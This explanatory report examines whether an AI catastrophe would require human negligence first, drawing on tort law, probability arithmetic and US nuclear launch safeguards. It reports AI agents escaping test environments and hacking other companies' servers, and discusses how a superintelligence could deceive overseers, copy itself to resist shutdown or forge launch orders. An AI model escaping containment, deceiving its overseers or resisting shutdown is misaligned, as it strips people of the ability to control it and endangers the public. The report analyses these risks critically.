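# Does an AI catastrophe require human negligence first?

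## What does the objection say, and who makes it?

The negligence objection is a common reply to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Its proponents argue that an AI is a program running on somebody's computers, so it could wreck a country's power grid or start a nuclear war only if people had first carelessly given it access to such systems or left that access open. The remedy, in their view, is to deny AI that access.

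Many of the warnings come from inside the field. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the most respected computer scientists signed it. In July 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that versions of their models had got out of closed test environments, reached the internet and hacked other companies' servers. That September a researcher named Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic because he thought its work was too dangerous, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. The objection is older than these warnings, and people have restated it after each round of them.

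### The terms

*Negligence* is failure to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would take against a foreseeable harm. It is much narrower than "human involvement". A bank clerk who follows all the bank's procedures for checking a caller's identity, but is still fooled by a skilled impostor, has contributed to the theft without being negligent.

*Access* means the systems, permissions and information channels through which an AI can affect the world. An AI may have access because someone granted it (an engineer issues a password), because someone left it open (a server still has its factory password), or because the AI took it (it breaks in through a flaw nobody knew about). Carelessness is a good description of the two password cases but a rather poor one of the break-in.

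AI systems often gain access through *delegation*, the handing over of a task or decision together with the access it requires. An AI that pays invoices, for example, must be able to move money. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers and waits, an *AI agent* pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or software, with limited human review.

Two safeguards come up often: a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out, and an *air gap*, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks. *NC3*, short for nuclear command, control and communications, consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or forbid nuclear use. Because people are part of NC3, someone who deceives the right officer has in a sense gained access to it.

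In this report, *catastrophe* means harm on the scale of a civilisation, and *extinction* means the death of every human. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. He told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he has in mind "the last human drawing the last breath". Evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe does not establish that it could cause extinction. The published debate often blurs the two, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) complain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They use "existential risk" to mean extinction because most of the dispute is about that, though philosophers often also count a permanent collapse of civilisation. Several objectors deny only that AI could cause extinction.

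### Two routes to a catastrophe

The cyber route runs roughly like this:

1. A developer or customer runs an AI agent on a machine that has some path to outside networks.
2. The agent gets into other organisations' computers through stolen passwords, software flaws or *social engineering*, which means deceiving or persuading people instead of defeating a technical barrier.
3. From there it reaches control systems, the computers that open valves, switch substations or steer farm machinery.
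4. It disables enough of them, for long enough, that people go without power, water or food.

An objector will say that somebody blundered at step 1, by giving the agent a way out or not watching it, or at step 3, by connecting a control system to a network when an air gap was possible.

How bad step 4 could get is a separate question. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press article printed in the Los Angeles Times, says the attacks on grids, water and banks that might follow could cost lives but might well not end humanity, and it cites experts who call the takeover itself far-fetched. *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), by the economics writer Noah Smith, describes a slower and worse version. Nearly every tractor,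 harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of that software before long. A malicious update could then stop the machines, and people would begin to starve within weeks. Smith does not rank this high among his fears, since people could probably use a different AI to repair the damage. But the case is awkward for the objector, because the AI would have its access as part of an ordinary job, without anyone's lapse in security.

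The nuclear route has fewer steps and a fork in the middle:

1. A state builds AI into its NC3, to sift sensor data, to advise commanders or, at the extreme, to order launches. Alternatively, an AI breaks in from outside.
2. Either the AI sends a launch command itself, or it leads people to launch, by showing them an attack that is not happening or by forging an order.
3. The country under attack fires back.

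Here the objector places the human blunder at step 1. That seems right for an AI with direct control over a nuclear launch, but it is less clear for a forged order. A program that can imitate a commander's voice might not need any position inside nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), only a way to reach someone who has one. How far a forged order could get depends on how real launch orders work.

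Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. The Associated Press reports that, according to RAND, this could change if states integrate AI into the chain of decision or if an AI gains unauthorised access. Integrating AI is a choice, as the objection requires, but unauthorised access results from a choice only if someone could reasonably have prevented it.

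### Where objectors place the blunder

The simplest version of the objection is advice about what to connect AI to. In 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, responded to a report on weaponised AI that the US State Department had commissioned. EFF argued that the "one easy way" to avoid much of the danger is to deny computers the capability to launch devastating weapons. People teach these systems and give them control of weapons, it said, and "We could just not." EFF also asks for protocols and safeguards so that nobody can use generative AI to impersonate or simulate a launch order. It presents the two requests as one simple idea, but they are quite different. A government can deny a computer launch authority by deciding to and sticking to the decision, whereas it has to keep countering forgers and can fail even if it takes every care.

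Smith (2023), in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, made a similar point with more scorn. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots.) He pictured an officer with the launch codes typing a question to a chatbot and obeying the answer, and called this a "remarkably dumb and silly way" to run a nuclear arsenal. He thought people that foolish would be far more likely to launch the missiles on their own. To the worry that an AI might talk people into a launch, Smith replied that cults and despots already do that, so the thing to fix is command systems that cannot withstand human error and madness. The computer scientist Andrew Ng went further and doubted that anyone was tempted to give AI control of a launch. Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, wrote that no nuclear power had publicly considered letting AI launch nuclear weapons autonomously. His point doesn't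 cover a state that rules out autonomous launch but still uses AI to interpret radar data for its officers.

In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker grants that one can always imagine a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", but his answer is "Don't build one." He argues that even an AI that wanted power would stay "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people supplied its processors, infrastructure and robots. He calls the disaster stories self-refuting because they require engineers gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine and idiotic enough to give it control of everything without testing it. As evidence that engineers are not so careless, he cites the safety record of rich societies, where death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks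 in the first half of the twentieth century.

Pinker predicts the restraint that EFF recommends, but the record he relies on supports his prediction less well than it first appears. By his own account, governments and engineers used accident statistics to make technology safer, so the accidents came first. That method works for cars, but it may not be available for a catastrophe that happens only once.

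Pinker may also have become less sure that people will hold back unprompted. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he signed a statement against Anthropic organised by the Center for AI Safety. The statement, as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), accuses the company of racing to be first to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could "escape human control". Signing it is consistent with "don't build one", but suggests he thought someone needed to be told.

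Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a version of the objection that relies on people stepping in much later. When an interviewer suggested in 2016 that AI might drive humanity extinct, he asked whether people would not notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues, who quote him, add that by 2023 he had come to call AI an existential risk, chiefly because of what malicious people might do with it. Others still use his old argument. In Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a physicist who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey lists the electricity, cooling, chips and networks on which AI depends, and argues that in most scenarios the hostile machine stops once someone cuts them off. On this version, the negligence would lie in leaving the machine on, and it hardly matters who connected it to what.

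Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the fullest statement of the objection in their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which places human decisions along the whole path to catastrophe. They argue that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the climate or habitat. They then ask what AI would need to do each of these.

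To compete with humans and do without them, AI would need mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres to run with no human labour. The objection's proponents call each large step towards such an economy a checkpoint, meaning a point at which people can see the danger growing and intervene. An AI cannot hunt people, but it could kill great numbers if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. Governments would have to build those weapons systems, which is another checkpoint. AI's energy use could also affect the climate, but it depends on data centres, and people decide whether to build them.

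Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building or deploying such things on its behalf. In two short paragraphs, they propose training people and developing software to counter AI deception, as organisations already do for phishing emails. That answer seems thin given how much depends on it, since every checkpoint relies on human decisions. The essay is more careful than most about scale. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed AI in a nuclear strike system could kill millions, and are sceptical only that a superintelligence, an AI better than humans at almost any cognitive task, would cause extinction.

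After the test breakouts of July 2026, the argument shifted from hypothetical weapons to the people supervising real systems. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), the columnist Michael Hiltzik writes that the systems were still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and "taken their eyes off the ball". He quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". Anthropic similarly attributed its own case to human error involving a testing partner. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, was the most definite. She says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that "very basic engineering practices" would have "perfectly prevented" OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging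 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Three strengths of the claim

These people agree on the slogan more than on the claim behind it. The objection comes in three strengths, each adding something to the one before:

1. *Necessity*: some human act is causally necessary for the catastrophe.
2. *Fault*: that act must be negligent.
3. *Easy prevention*: because the act is negligent, it is easy to prevent.

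Everyone quoted so far accepts some version of the claim that an AI catastrophe requires human negligence. Hiltzik's version is very broad: he writes that nothing AI does happens entirely on its own, which would be true of any machine ever built. Swoboda and colleagues formally examine what logically follows from the requirement alone.

The argument of Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers, seems to need only the claim that human action is necessary for a catastrophe. His group studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and the deliberate alteration of the climate, and found that all three threats require human action and that anyone attempting extinction would face heavy constraints. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer's 2025 article, likewise bases its doubt on the difficulty of killing everybody. Hiltzik cites this work to support his complaint about inattentive handlers, but it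 doesn't quite support that complaint, because the human in RAND's pathogen scenario is carrying out a deliberate attack. Schmidt's later worry was also about malicious people. If a catastrophe needs a malicious human, then human action is necessary, but this doesn't show that negligence is.

Pinker's argument depends on human fault, and so does Smith's 2023 argument, at least about launch authority, because both say that only fools would make the necessary mistake. Mitchell and Khlaaf claim that people were at fault in a particular event. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, interprets the same event the other way. It draws on Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, that even flawless management cannot prevent every accident in a sufficiently complex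 technology. Nobody in this exchange doubts that people built the agents and set them running, so they agree that human action was necessary and disagree only about fault. Khlaaf probably has the better case on the incident itself, if Hiltzik is right that OpenAI had deliberately disabled guardrails that would have prevented the hack. But Perrow's argument is about accidents over the long run, so one preventable accident does little to refute it.

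The objection gets its practical force from the claim that prevention is easy, and EFF, Pinker and Khlaaf all rely on that claim. Schmidt, like Richards and colleagues, argues for the same conclusion but says little about carelessness. They think prevention is feasible because people would see the danger in time and still be able to act. Their version depends on both of those conditions, regardless of who is at fault.

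Someone can blame human negligence for the danger of AI and still deny that the danger is easy to prevent. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that creating AI systems that could go rogue and kill people already amounts to the crime of endangerment. It also argues that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and that no amount of investment is likely to change this soon.

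Smith has since moved in that direction. Early in 2026 he wrote that in 2023 he had missed that language models can write computer code as well as talk, and so can act as agents. He now most fears engineered viruses, which belong to neither route, but his reason for changing his mind applies to those routes too. He expects economic pressure to take humans out of the loop wherever it can. People would still be doing the delegating, so his new view keeps the claim of necessity, but it drops the assumption that they would have to be fools to delegate.

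## If a human lapse is necessary, what follows?

If the objectors are right that no AI catastrophe can happen unless a person slips up first, it seems to follow that we can prevent one by preventing such lapses, and that little else needs attention. Whether this follows is a question of logic, which we can settle without evidence about missiles or power grids. Swoboda and colleagues examined two arguments of this kind, which they pieced together from interviews, blog posts and opinion articles. They do not attribute either argument as a whole to any one critic, so a flaw in the reconstruction isn't necessarily a flaw in what Pinker or Richards and colleagues wrote.

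### The Argument from Human Frailty

By *frailty* Swoboda and colleagues mean the ordinary limits of human beings, such as poor foresight, faulty reasoning, selfishness and recklessness. Organisations have frailties as well as individuals, and the frailty may show when people design a system, use it or regulate it. The term even covers deliberate misuse, so it is much wider than negligence. The argument runs:

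1. Human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing an existential risk.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway, quite apart from extinction.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

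The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

The second premise promises less than it seems to. If a catastrophe cannot happen without a lapse, then a world with no lapses has no catastrophes. But nobody expects to abolish lapses, only to have fewer of them, and for that one needs probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(lapse) × P(catastrophe, given a lapse)

If a catastrophe requires a human lapse, it can be no more likely than a lapse. That is reassuring if lapses are rare, but it barely limits the risk if they happen every week. A necessary condition may also be impractical to remove. House fires need air, but people don't prevent them by removing the air.

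Swoboda and colleagues first criticize the fifth premise. To reduce the relevant frailties, people have to know which ones they are, and finding out may require studying the scenarios that the argument sets aside. For example, a company can hardly train its staff to resist an AI's deception without some idea of how the AI would deceive them. A defender of the argument would also have to explain why people cannot work on human failings and takeover scenarios at the same time.

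The more damaging criticism concerns the first premise. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately, none of whom shows a worrying frailty, but whose results are dangerous in combination. A defender can reply that whoever combined the results without thinking about the danger was careless, or that the researchers should have talked to each other. Swoboda and colleagues grant that this reply has merit. But if every proposed counterexample contains a frailty somewhere, the premise is true of all technology, because any bridge collapse or harmful drug can eventually be traced to a person who could have chosen differently. The advice to "reduce frailty" then amounts to advice to make fewer mistakes. To make that advice useful, the defender has to name particular mistakes and remedies, which requires studying the scenarios.

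This *triviality problem* also affects Hiltzik's very broad version of the objection, and it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

Two other criticisms do depend on it. Swoboda and colleagues point out that if superintelligent AI is an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. They also cite researchers who doubt that humans can monitor an AI with abilities as general as their own. Neither criticism works against someone who expects AI to stay well below that level. Swoboda and colleagues add that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one camp must be badly wrong. That is a good reason for humility, but the worried camp could be the one that is wrong.

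### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

The second argument needs no claim about carelessness. It starts from the premise that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. Swoboda and colleagues list five:

- People build the AI.
- They give up control of the resources it runs on.
- They develop a fully automated economy.
- They grant it access to weapons of mass destruction.
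- They fail to shut it down once it becomes a threat.

At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene, so, the argument concludes, they are able to prevent the catastrophe.

This argument is much stronger if the checkpoints fail independently. If the AI must get past all five, people need to succeed at only one, and if each checkpoint failed independently one time in ten, all five would fail only one time in 100,000. But the failures might well have a common cause. An AI that could deceive the people watching it at one checkpoint could probably deceive them at the next, and then the true figure might be much closer to one in ten. An opportunity to intervene also does little good if people don't know they have it, just as a driver won't brake for a car she doesn't see.

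Swoboda and colleagues separate the decision to build a superintelligence from the four checkpoints that follow once it exists. They find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could take what people declined to give it. It could earn money on the financial markets, impersonate people to get their help, and break into military networks through *zero-days*, which are software flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. Before anyone tried to switch it off, it could copy itself to other machines or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that a shutdown would do great damage.

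This reply relies mostly on the definition of superintelligence. A system that is by definition far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking will naturally be good at obtaining things that people withhold. The reply shouldn't persuade someone who doubts that such a system is coming, or someone who thinks an air gap would hold however clever the AI was. Anyone who applies it to a weaker system has to show each of these abilities separately.

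There is already evidence that an AI need not be superhuman at everything to find openings that people missed. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites Anthropic's announcement that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, though finding flaws in common software is still some way from breaking into a missile system. An AI may not need much intelligence to become hard to shut down, either. If hospitals and banks come to rely on a system, switching it off will disrupt their work, whether or not the system planned it that way.

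Swoboda and colleagues find a different checkpoint more promising, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. Their doubts about this checkpoint are about people, so those doubts apply however capable AI turns out to be. First, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous. That may be hard, because models have gained abilities their developers did not predict, and the tools for inspecting a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Second, people would have to cooperate to stop anyone from building it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause for six months, and no lab did. Swoboda and colleagues infer that labs that would not pause when profits were small cannot be relied on to pause when the stakes are highest.

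That inference is somewhat hasty. The labs may have declined because they didn't think the models of 2023 were dangerous, and convincing evidence of danger might change their behavior. But that could prevent a catastrophe only if the evidence came before the dangerous system did.

### What the law means by negligence

"Frailty" covers too much, so the objector would do better to speak of negligence, which courts have a developed test for. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, lists three main factors for judging whether someone took reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of taking precautions. The passage is reprinted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open legal casebook.

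Judge Learned Hand expressed these factors as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court in New York. On 4 January 1944, while a tug was moving barges around New York harbour, a deckhand and a harbourmaster from the tug readjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C* and did it badly. The barge drifted off with five others and hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's bottom. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant who should have been there had left 21 hours before the barge broke loose, and he later made up a story to explain his absence.

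Was it negligent of the barge's owner to leave her unattended? Hand wrote P for the probability that she would break away, L for the loss if she did, and B for the burden of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

None of the three is fixed. A storm or a crowded harbour makes an accident more likely. Hand observed that a barge must not be its attendant's prison, so constant attendance is a real burden. He and his colleagues decided that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because the harbour was at the height of wartime activity and tugs were shifting barges all day. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, and the tug's owner and the company that employed the harbourmaster bore the rest. Reasonable care includes guarding against other people's mistakes, and Hand thought the barge's owner should have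 expected some carelessness, because men who work in haste sometimes do poor work.

The same test can be applied to an AI system. Suppose that a company runs an AI agent and could add a safeguard for $2 million. Without it there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent will cause a loss of $5 billion. The expected loss is $500,000, so the company may reasonably do without the safeguard. If the possible loss is instead $10 trillion, spread over everyone in the world, the expected loss is $1 billion, and leaving out the safeguard is clearly negligent. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the verdict can move while the company's behaviour stays the same:

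| Possible loss | Chance without the safeguard | Expected loss | Is it negligent to omit a $2 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | No |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | Yes |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10 million | $1 million | No |

Whether the company was negligent depends on what it could foresee and whose losses count. With $10 trillion at stake, omitting the safeguard becomes negligent once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 5 million. Probably no one could measure a chance that small for a new kind of AI agent, so two careful people could easily reach opposite verdicts. Some legal scholars also dispute that Hand's formula correctly defines negligence.

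*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that it may be difficult to prove a developer negligent, because agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. It also warns against accepting that developers can accurately forecast their products' benefits but cannot foresee the harms. One way around the difficulty is to describe the harm more generally. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses the view that alignment failures, in which an AI does something its makers did not intend, are foreseeable as a class even when nobody could have foreseen the particular failure. It accepts that this view helps to show that developers owe some duty of care, but not that it settles how to divide the fault when several people and an AI have all contributed to the harm.

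Describing harms generally also brings back the triviality problem. Every operator could have foreseen a harm described broadly enough ("the AI did something harmful"), though a narrow enough description makes any harm unforeseeable. Lawyers have long complained about this, and Owen (2009) quotes the remark that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing." An objector can always classify an AI catastrophe as negligent by describing the harm broadly, but the claim then gives no guidance about what to do differently.

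The law is fairly clear about whose losses count. A company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, as an article in Lawfare explains, so the $10 trillion belongs in the calculation even if other people would bear almost all of that loss. The company's private calculation may be different, since it cannot lose more than it owns. Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

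Ramakrishnan has an example that shows how far apart the two calculations can be. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in damage. It can choose one of three safety programmes:

- A basic programme costs $10 million and reduces the risk to 1%.
- An advanced programme costs $50 million and reduces it to 0.5%.
- A comprehensive programme costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1%.

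The comprehensive programme is well worth it for society, because it costs $190 million more than the basic one and removes a further $1.8 billion of expected damage. But if the developer has to pay for any damage regardless of fault, it still cannot lose more than $5 billion, so the extra safety is worth only $45 million to it. A purely self-interested developer would therefore stop at the basic programme. Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend negligence law, because a developer that can escape liability by taking good care has a reason to spend more. He adds that the strength of that reason depends on how well the developer expects courts to recognise good care.

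A company cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors are no more careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care. An entire industry can therefore be negligent. This makes it easier for the objector to find fault, but a lapse shared by a whole industry is unlikely to be easy to prevent.

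The hardest case is one where a developer takes every known precaution and still releases a model with a serious risk, because nobody knows how to make it safer. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil argues that under current American law developers are liable only if they omit a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a company runs all the standard tests and someone then tricks the model into running a huge internet scam, the company will probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

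Ramakrishnan disagrees. He argues that going ahead despite a large risk that nobody can reduce may itself be negligent. He cites a British judge, Lord Reid, who thought a club should not play cricket on a ground that is too dangerous for it. He also cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to take.

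Both answers are awkward for the objector. If Weil is right, an AI catastrophe could happen without anyone being legally negligent. If Ramakrishnan is right, somebody would have been negligent for not keeping the model off the market altogether, but that precaution is much harder to obtain than a better password.

### When someone else comes through the open door

The person who leaves a system open often isn't the one who does the damage. *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English case, concerned a decorator who was alone in a client's home. He did not lock the front door when he went to fetch more wallpaper, and a thief got in before he returned. The thief caused the loss, but the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable too, because leaving the door unlocked breached his duty to take reasonable care against thieves.

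American law has a similar rule. Under the Second Restatement, as H2O's *Class 20* summarises it, a later crime does not end a negligent person's liability if the crime was a foreseeable result of the negligence, or if the likelihood of such a crime was what made the conduct negligent. In 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court extended this kind of reasoning to a data breach. Employees of a large medical centre had sued after their personal and financial data was stolen, and two lower courts had ruled against them. According to the law firm Saul Ewing Arnstein & Lehr, the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the employees, holding that an employer must take reasonable care of staff data it keeps on an internet-accessible system and that the hackers' crime does not bar the claim.

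This supports the objector on the question of fault. An operator that leaves open a path an AI agent could foreseeably use cannot excuse itself by blaming the agent or a criminal who was using it.

Courts disagree, however, about how likely the later wrong has to be. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (Court of Appeal, 1981), a homeowner sued a London council over nearly £30,000 of damage and theft by squatters. The official who first heard the claim had rejected it, relying on Lord Reid's view that the later act must have been "very likely to happen" and that a mere foreseeable possibility is not enough. That standard would excuse almost anyone whose lapse led to an AI catastrophe, since any single lapse is very unlikely to lead to one.

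Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, criticize the Third Restatement for treating people who create the opportunity for someone else's wrong the same as people whose carelessness directly causes harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* takes a middle position. It would let developers blame an intruder only for a sophisticated *jailbreak*, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, because otherwise a developer could keep weak safeguards and blame whoever defeated them.

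All these rules determine who should pay after the damage. The threat of paying may make some people more careful beforehand, but it works poorly when the loss would bankrupt the operator, and not at all when no courts would be left to enforce the rules.

### How many people have to be careful

Objectors often treat "someone would have to slip" as a reassuring condition. How reassuring it is depends on how many people could be the someone. If each of *n* operators has the same independent chance *p* of a serious lapse in a given year, the chance of at least one lapse among them is

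1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, each operator has one serious lapse every thousand years on average, which would be an impressive record for most organisations. With nine operators, the number of states with nuclear weapons, the chance of at least one lapse in a year is about 0.9%. With 1,000 operators, it is about 63%. Over ten years, the chance rises to about 9% for nine operators, and a lapse is almost certain for 1,000. For 1,000 operators to have the same yearly risk as nine, each would have to cut its own yearly chance of a lapse to about 1 in 111,000.

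In this calculation, the operator who slips need not be negligent. Under Hand's test, an operator that already goes a thousand years between lapses may reasonably decide that further precautions would cost more than they save. With so many operators, it can be nearly certain that one will slip even when none has been careless.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the real rate of serious lapses, and it surely varies between operators. Lapses are not independent, because operators buy the same software, copy each other's habits and may all run the same AI model. This correlation makes it less likely that at least one operator lapses in a given year, but more likely that many lapse together. In the extreme case, all 1,000 would lapse together once in a thousand years, and the average number of lapses per year would be unchanged. For a catastrophe that requires many systems to fail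 at once, such as the collapse of a whole country's food or power supplies, this is probably worse than separate failures spread over many years.

Most lapses lead to nothing worse than a theft or a few hours without service, and a lapse in a nuclear command system is presumably far more dangerous than one at a water company. If 1 in 100 lapses among the nine operators led to a catastrophe, but only 1 in 10,000 among the thousand, the yearly risk would be roughly 1 in 10,000 for both groups. The number of operators alone is therefore not enough to determine which route to a catastrophe is more dangerous.

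The objector's advice is more useful when few parties have to follow it. Nine governments can each decide to keep AI away from a few closely guarded systems and can afford to pay people to check that it stays away. If thousands of hospitals, farms, banks and water companies get the same advice, it will fail somewhere nearly every year, even if almost all of them follow it.

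## Does the nuclear route need someone to connect AI to the weapons?

Nuclear weapons are a good place to start an argument that prevention is easy, because each of the nine governments that have them has its own strong reasons to stop anyone else from firing them. Whether an AI could start a nuclear war without anyone connecting it to the weapons depends on how a launch happens, and the United States has published a good deal about that.

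### From a warning to a launch

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, explains that he needs nobody's agreement and that neither his generals nor Congress can overrule him. If he were responding to an attack, events would go roughly like this:

1. *Detection.* Infrared satellites spot missiles as they launch, and radars on the ground track them in flight.
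2. *Assessment.* A warning system combines the data to judge whether an attack is under way. It draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared.
3. *Advice.* The president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) and other commanders. They describe the apparent attack and explain his options.
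4. *Decision.* He chooses a war plan from a book in the "football", a case that a military aide keeps close to him. If there is time, he can ask for a different plan.
5. *Authentication.* He identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes from a card that he carries, known as the "biscuit".
6. *Order.* A command centre at the Pentagon turns his decision into a coded message and sends it to the crews of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles.
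7. *Launch.* The crews check the message and carry it out.

The advisers may matter less than step 3 suggests. According to Global Zero (2020), which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, some advisers fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who join speak only if the president asks for their views.

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide whether to launch. He can also use nuclear weapons first, without any warning of an attack, in which case the process starts with his decision.

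### What a program would have to get past

An AI that broke into these networks and tried to fire a missile by itself would need a valid launch code, because crews on land, at sea and in the air all depend on a code from outside. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear weapons, also describes the *permissive action link*, a lock on some weapons that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code.

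The AI would then need people to carry out the launch. Two officers staff each launch control centre for land-based missiles, and they must turn their keys together. At one historic site the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. Turning the keys casts only one "launch vote". According to Air Force Global Strike Command, a launch takes votes from two separate crews, which prevents one crew from "going rogue". An AI that controlled every screen in a launch centre would still have to get several trained officers to act.

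The warhead also contains switches called *strong links*, which isolate the parts that set off the explosion. One opens only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, and locks if it receives any other. The weapon does not store this pattern, so a human has to enter it. A second opens only if the warhead's sensors detect the expected flight path. Anyone who works on a nuclear weapon must also follow the *two-person rule*, which requires a second qualified person who could notice a wrong or unauthorised action.

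These procedures also limit how far a forged order could get. A program that imitated the president's voice perfectly would still lack the codes on his card. If it bypassed the Pentagon and wrote to the crews directly, it would lack the launch codes. The American system therefore already largely meets EFF's request for protocols against simulated launch orders, though someone could still steal codes or trick their holders into revealing them.

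The handbook requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. This design standard applies to a weapon that has not yet received its enabling signals, so it does not measure the chance that a crew would obey a convincing forged order. The handbook also notes that not every weapon has every feature.

Nobody is known to have launched or detonated a nuclear weapon without authority in the roughly 80 years since the first ones were built, despite coups, the collapse of the Soviet Union and a great deal of espionage. This shows that governments can restrict access to a few dangerous systems for decades, even against clever opponents. Pinker's claim that engineers are not so careless looks strongest here.

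How much the record proves about the future is a matter of arithmetic. If the chance of an unauthorised use is *p* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of 80 years without one is

(1 − p)⁸⁰

With p at 3.7%, this comes to about 5%. So the record makes a yearly chance much above 3.7% hard to believe, but it cannot by itself show that the chance is as low as one in a thousand. The codes, keys and switches are better evidence for a very low figure. But every intruder they have kept out so far was human, and other nuclear powers have told the public much less about their safeguards.

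Even so, the objector is largely right about direct launch. As far as public sources show, software could not fire an American nuclear weapon unless people first removed several barriers. Removing them for an untested AI would be negligent by Hand's test because the possible loss is so large.

A government might still remove a barrier deliberately, for reasons it considers good. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union brought into service a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the "Dead Hand" by Western writers. Once the leadership had activated it in a crisis, it monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the high command. It could then launch rockets that flew over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. According to most accounts, a few officers in a deep bunker would have made the final decision, though Soviet designers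 had considered leaving them out.

The United States once had rockets of this kind too, but they had no automatic trigger. They could relay a launch code to the missile fields if other communications failed, and they went out of service after 1991, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*.

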